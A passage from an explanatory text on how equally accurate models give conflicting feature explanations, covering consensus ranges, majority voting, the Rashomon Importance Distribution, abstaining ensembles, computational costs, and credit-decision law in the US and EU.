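Here L is the best model's loss, ε is the highest loss allowed, and c depends on the data and on the claim being tested. Allowing four times as much extra loss therefore doubles the range.

For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that can be formed from at least m of them. A forest's SHAP value is the average of its trees' values, so the lowest value comes from the m trees with the lowest values. If four trees give income SHAP values of 2, 5, 9 and 12 points, forests of at least three trees give it values between 5.3 and 8.7. They choose m so that even the worst of these forests is good enough. This leaves out some good forests with fewer than m trees, and one of those might break the consensus.

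They also applied the method to the sale prices of 1,446 houses, allowing an extra error of only $200. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the best model's prediction, but the sign of this effect varied across the good models, so the garage was dropped from the explanation. Predictions for this house ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, which shows that a small margin in average error can allow large differences in a single case. For a house that sold for $466,000, overall quality ranked first in every model, but every prediction was between $350,000 and $415,000, at least $51,000 too low.

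The choice of ε matters more here than for an average, because a single extra model can remove a claim. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible claims that remain at each value of ε and choose a point where the curve levels off, so that a slightly wider margin would change little. They had already removed one feature from each highly correlated pair in the housing data, which probably made consensus easier to reach.

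Leaving disputed features out of an audit report can mislead readers. Laberge and colleagues fitted kernel models to COMPAS scores and compared two men from ProPublica's report, a black 22-year-old with no prior offences and a score of 6, and a white 54-year-old with three prior offences and a score of 3. In the best model, race accounted for part of the difference. Some models with a loss up to 2 per cent higher gave race the opposite sign, while age remained the most important feature in all of them. A report limited to the consensus would mention age and leave out race, the feature the audit was about. The conflict shows only that these data and models cannot settle the role of race, and Laberge and colleagues warn against treating their models as facts about COMPAS. An auditor should list the disputed features next to the agreed ones.

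### Taking a majority

If all good models must agree on a claim, a single disagreement is enough to reject it. Li requires only a majority, using explanations written by a language model. The model describes the patterns in a table of data, predicts outcomes from its description, and revises the description after seeing its errors. Li repeats the process with differently worded instructions, hiding a random fifth of the features in each round. The language model then breaks every explanation into single claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when the customer is new", and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

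Accuracy in predicting clicks on live streams rose from 75.5 per cent with one explanation to 77.1 per cent with 50, and 100 gave no further gain. However, explanations from one language model are not independent, because they can share its errors, just as networks can share a shortcut.

Majority voting can also produce contradictory claims. Suppose one explanation ranks income above debt above age, another ranks debt above age above income, and a third ranks age above income above debt. Income then outweighs debt in two of the three explanations, debt outweighs age in two, and age outweighs income in two. No single ranking satisfies all three majority claims. A rule that requires unanimity cannot produce this contradiction, because every claim it keeps is true in every model.

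Li states that the combined explanation is a claim about the population the data came from. It is useful to a manager who wants to know what attracts viewers, but it doesn't give the reasons for any particular model's decision.

### Reporting a range

For a single applicant, the simplest report gives each feature's lowest and highest contribution among the good models. In the partial-order example, income contributed 9 to 12 points and debt 7 to 11. Overlapping ranges do not by themselves make the order uncertain. If income contributes 12 points and debt 11 in one model, and 9 and 8 in another, the ranges overlap although income is one point ahead in both. The analyst should therefore also report the lowest and highest values of income minus debt, which are both 1 here and are −2 and 4 in the partial-order example.

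Another weakness of a range for the whole data set is that the set of good models can change when the data do. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 resamples from a data set of 124 cases and listed all the good sparse trees for each. The number of good trees varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree relied on it. Two researchers using the same method on samples from the same source could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the feature is necessary.

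Their remedy is to combine the resamples into one distribution. For each resample, the analyst finds every good model, calculates the feature's importance in each, and records the share of models in which it is at most k. The Rashomon Importance Distribution is the average of these shares over B resamples:

RID(k) = (1/B) Σ_b (good models in resample b with importance ≤ k) / (all good models in resample b)

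Repeating this for every k gives the whole curve, from which the analyst can read a median or a range.

Averaging the shares across resamples stops large Rashomon sets from dominating. Suppose one resample has 10 good models, 5 of which give the feature an importance of at most 0.1, and another has 10,000, 1,000 of which do. The shares are 0.5 and 0.1, so RID(0.1) is 0.3. Pooling all 10,010 models would give about 0.1, because the first resample would have almost no effect.

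*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the distribution because it accounts for instability from both the choice among good models and small changes to the data. The distribution works with almost any measure of a feature's importance. Donnelly and colleagues used it to look for genes that predict the amount of HIV in patients' cells, and found LINC00486, which nobody had previously linked to HIV. This is a sensible use because the gene is a candidate for laboratory tests.

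To connect the distribution to the real process behind the data, Donnelly and colleagues have to assume that models with nearly the right loss also have nearly the right importances. The always-equal features x₁ and x₂ violate that assumption. If only x₁ affects the outcome, the model g = x₂ has exactly the right loss but gives x₁ no importance, however many resamples the analyst draws. A value of 0.3 on the curve means that, on average, 30 per cent of good models give the feature little importance, not that the feature has a 30 per cent probability of being unimportant. The method also needs the full set of good models, which analysts can list for few model classes.

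### Withholding the answer

An organisation can refuse to answer when its models conflict. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) describes ensembles that predict only when enough members agree and otherwise abstain. The results below are for German Credit, with members that differed only in the random seed.

| Members | Abstains | Correct, out of all cases | Correct, out of cases answered | Ordinary ensemble |
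|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% | – | 74.5% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 57.6% | 81% | 74.6% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 66.4% | 80% | 74.7% |

The ensemble of five always abstains because even a unanimous vote of five cannot pass a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If each member voted by tossing a coin, all five would agree 2 × (½)⁵, or 6.25 per cent, of the time. Larger ensembles abstain less, but even an ensemble of 20 abstains on about one applicant in six, and someone else has to decide those cases. On the census income data, an ensemble of 20 abstained in only 2.4 per cent of cases.

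Abstaining when the models' votes split protects the prediction more than the explanation. An ensemble of f and g would answer every recorded case, although their explanations differ. To catch such cases, the organisation has to compare the explanations, for example with the reliability score described earlier. It should also publish how often it withholds an explanation in each group of applicants.

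### What the comparison costs

Explaining often costs more than training. If the explainer combines each of 1,000 samples with 100 background rows, then explaining 1,000 cases for 5 models takes

1,000 × 100 × 5 × 1,000 = 500 million evaluations

At 10,000 evaluations a second, this takes about 14 hours. At 100 a second, which might be the rate for a black box queried remotely, it takes 58 days. Rerunning the explainer on one model to measure its noise adds another 100 million evaluations.

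Analysts can reduce the computation for tree models by using TreeSHAP, which needs no sampling. They can also explain 200 randomly chosen cases instead of 1,000, which cuts the work by four fifths. If two models agree on the top feature in half of all cases, the smaller sample raises the standard error of that figure from 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points. That is often precise enough for an average, but 200 cases may be too few to check small groups.

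The computation needed for training varies enormously. Ley and colleagues trained 5,000 small networks on consumer processors, which nobody could do with large language models. The Rashomon Importance Distribution requires listing all the good trees once per resample. TreeFARMS took 46 seconds to list them for one small benchmark, and at that rate 500 resamples would take over six hours.

Comparing models before deployment takes computation only once, but serving an ensemble adds computation to every prediction. Four networks with 20 noisy copies each need 80 evaluations per prediction, compared with one for a single network. Ley and colleagues list the computation needed to run so many models among the limitations of their method. Li reports that the language-model system costs 0.4 cents per thousand predictions to serve, compared with less than 0.1 cents for boosted trees, and takes about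 20 minutes to train per round instead of less than one. Li estimates that the extra accuracy is worth 2 cents per thousand predictions. This assumes that each additional correct prediction earns the platform's average advertising revenue per viewing, which nobody tested in use.

The time people spend reading explanations is easy to overlook. Five models with five top features each produce 25 numbers per applicant. At one minute per applicant, reading the comparisons for 1,000 applicants takes about 17 hours. It makes more sense to calculate agreement for every applicant and read only a random sample and the worst conflicts.

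### The reasons for the actual decision

An average, partial order or majority of explanations may not match the model in use. Suppose the bank in the partial-order example has deployed model B, which gave debt 11 points and income 9. Income is the main reason in the average, and neither is the main reason in the partial order. But model B refused the applicant mainly because of debt, and paying off debt would help most with that model. The comparison is still useful to the bank because it shows that the main reason might change at the next retraining, but it should not replace model B's reason in the letter.

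The same holds in American law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, or offer to give them on request. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. A lender therefore can't drop a principal reason because explanations from other models conflict with it, or withhold all the reasons because they are unstable.

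The commentary does leave the lender some choice of method. It accepts reasons based on how far the applicant's score on each factor falls below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. A lender using SHAP makes the same choice when it picks background cases, and the two averages can produce different reasons from the same model. A lender should choose one method in advance and keep to it.

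In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract of 10 euros a month after an automated credit check (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The court held that EU data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. That depends on the deployed model and cannot be determined from other models of equal accuracy. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

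Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring of individuals, among other uses, but only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so organisations should get legal advice on whether it already applies to them.

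A bank that finds its reasons too unstable to defend has better options than sending a vague letter. Before deployment, it can choose a model whose explanations change less, or choose an ensemble and give reasons based on the whole ensemble. After deployment, it can pass the affected cases to a member of staff, who must give the reasons for their own decision.

### A template for the report

Others can use a comparison only if they know what the analyst compared and how. The entries below are invented examples for a bank that has deployed one neural network.

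| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question and reader | Will the main reasons for refusals survive retraining? For the bank's risk committee |
| Deployed model | Network 1, with an error rate of 10.0% on 5,000 validation cases |
| Comparison models | Four networks with new starting weights, data order and dropout. All are within one percentage point of the lowest error rate |
| Cases | 1,000 test cases, drawn at random. All five networks made the same decision in 870, and the results below cover only these |
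| Explanation settings | SHAP values for the probability of default, marginal rule, 1,000 samples, the same 100 background cases for every network |
| Noise | Two runs on network 1 had a top-three overlap of 0.97 |
| Agreement | The networks had an average top-three overlap of 0.74, where chance would give 0.15 with 20 features. The lowest figure for any group was 0.58, for applicants under 25 |
| Likely cause | Income and debt are correlated and often swap places. Treating them as one feature removes most of the conflict |
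| What all five agree on | For 80% of refused applicants, income and debt each count for more than missed payments |
| What remains in dispute | For 31% of refused applicants, whether income or debt counts for more |
| Reasons sent to applicants | Those of network 1 only |
| Cost | 600 million evaluations, including the noise check, in 17 hours |
| Not tested | Other model classes, new samples of applicants, and cases on which the networks' decisions differ |
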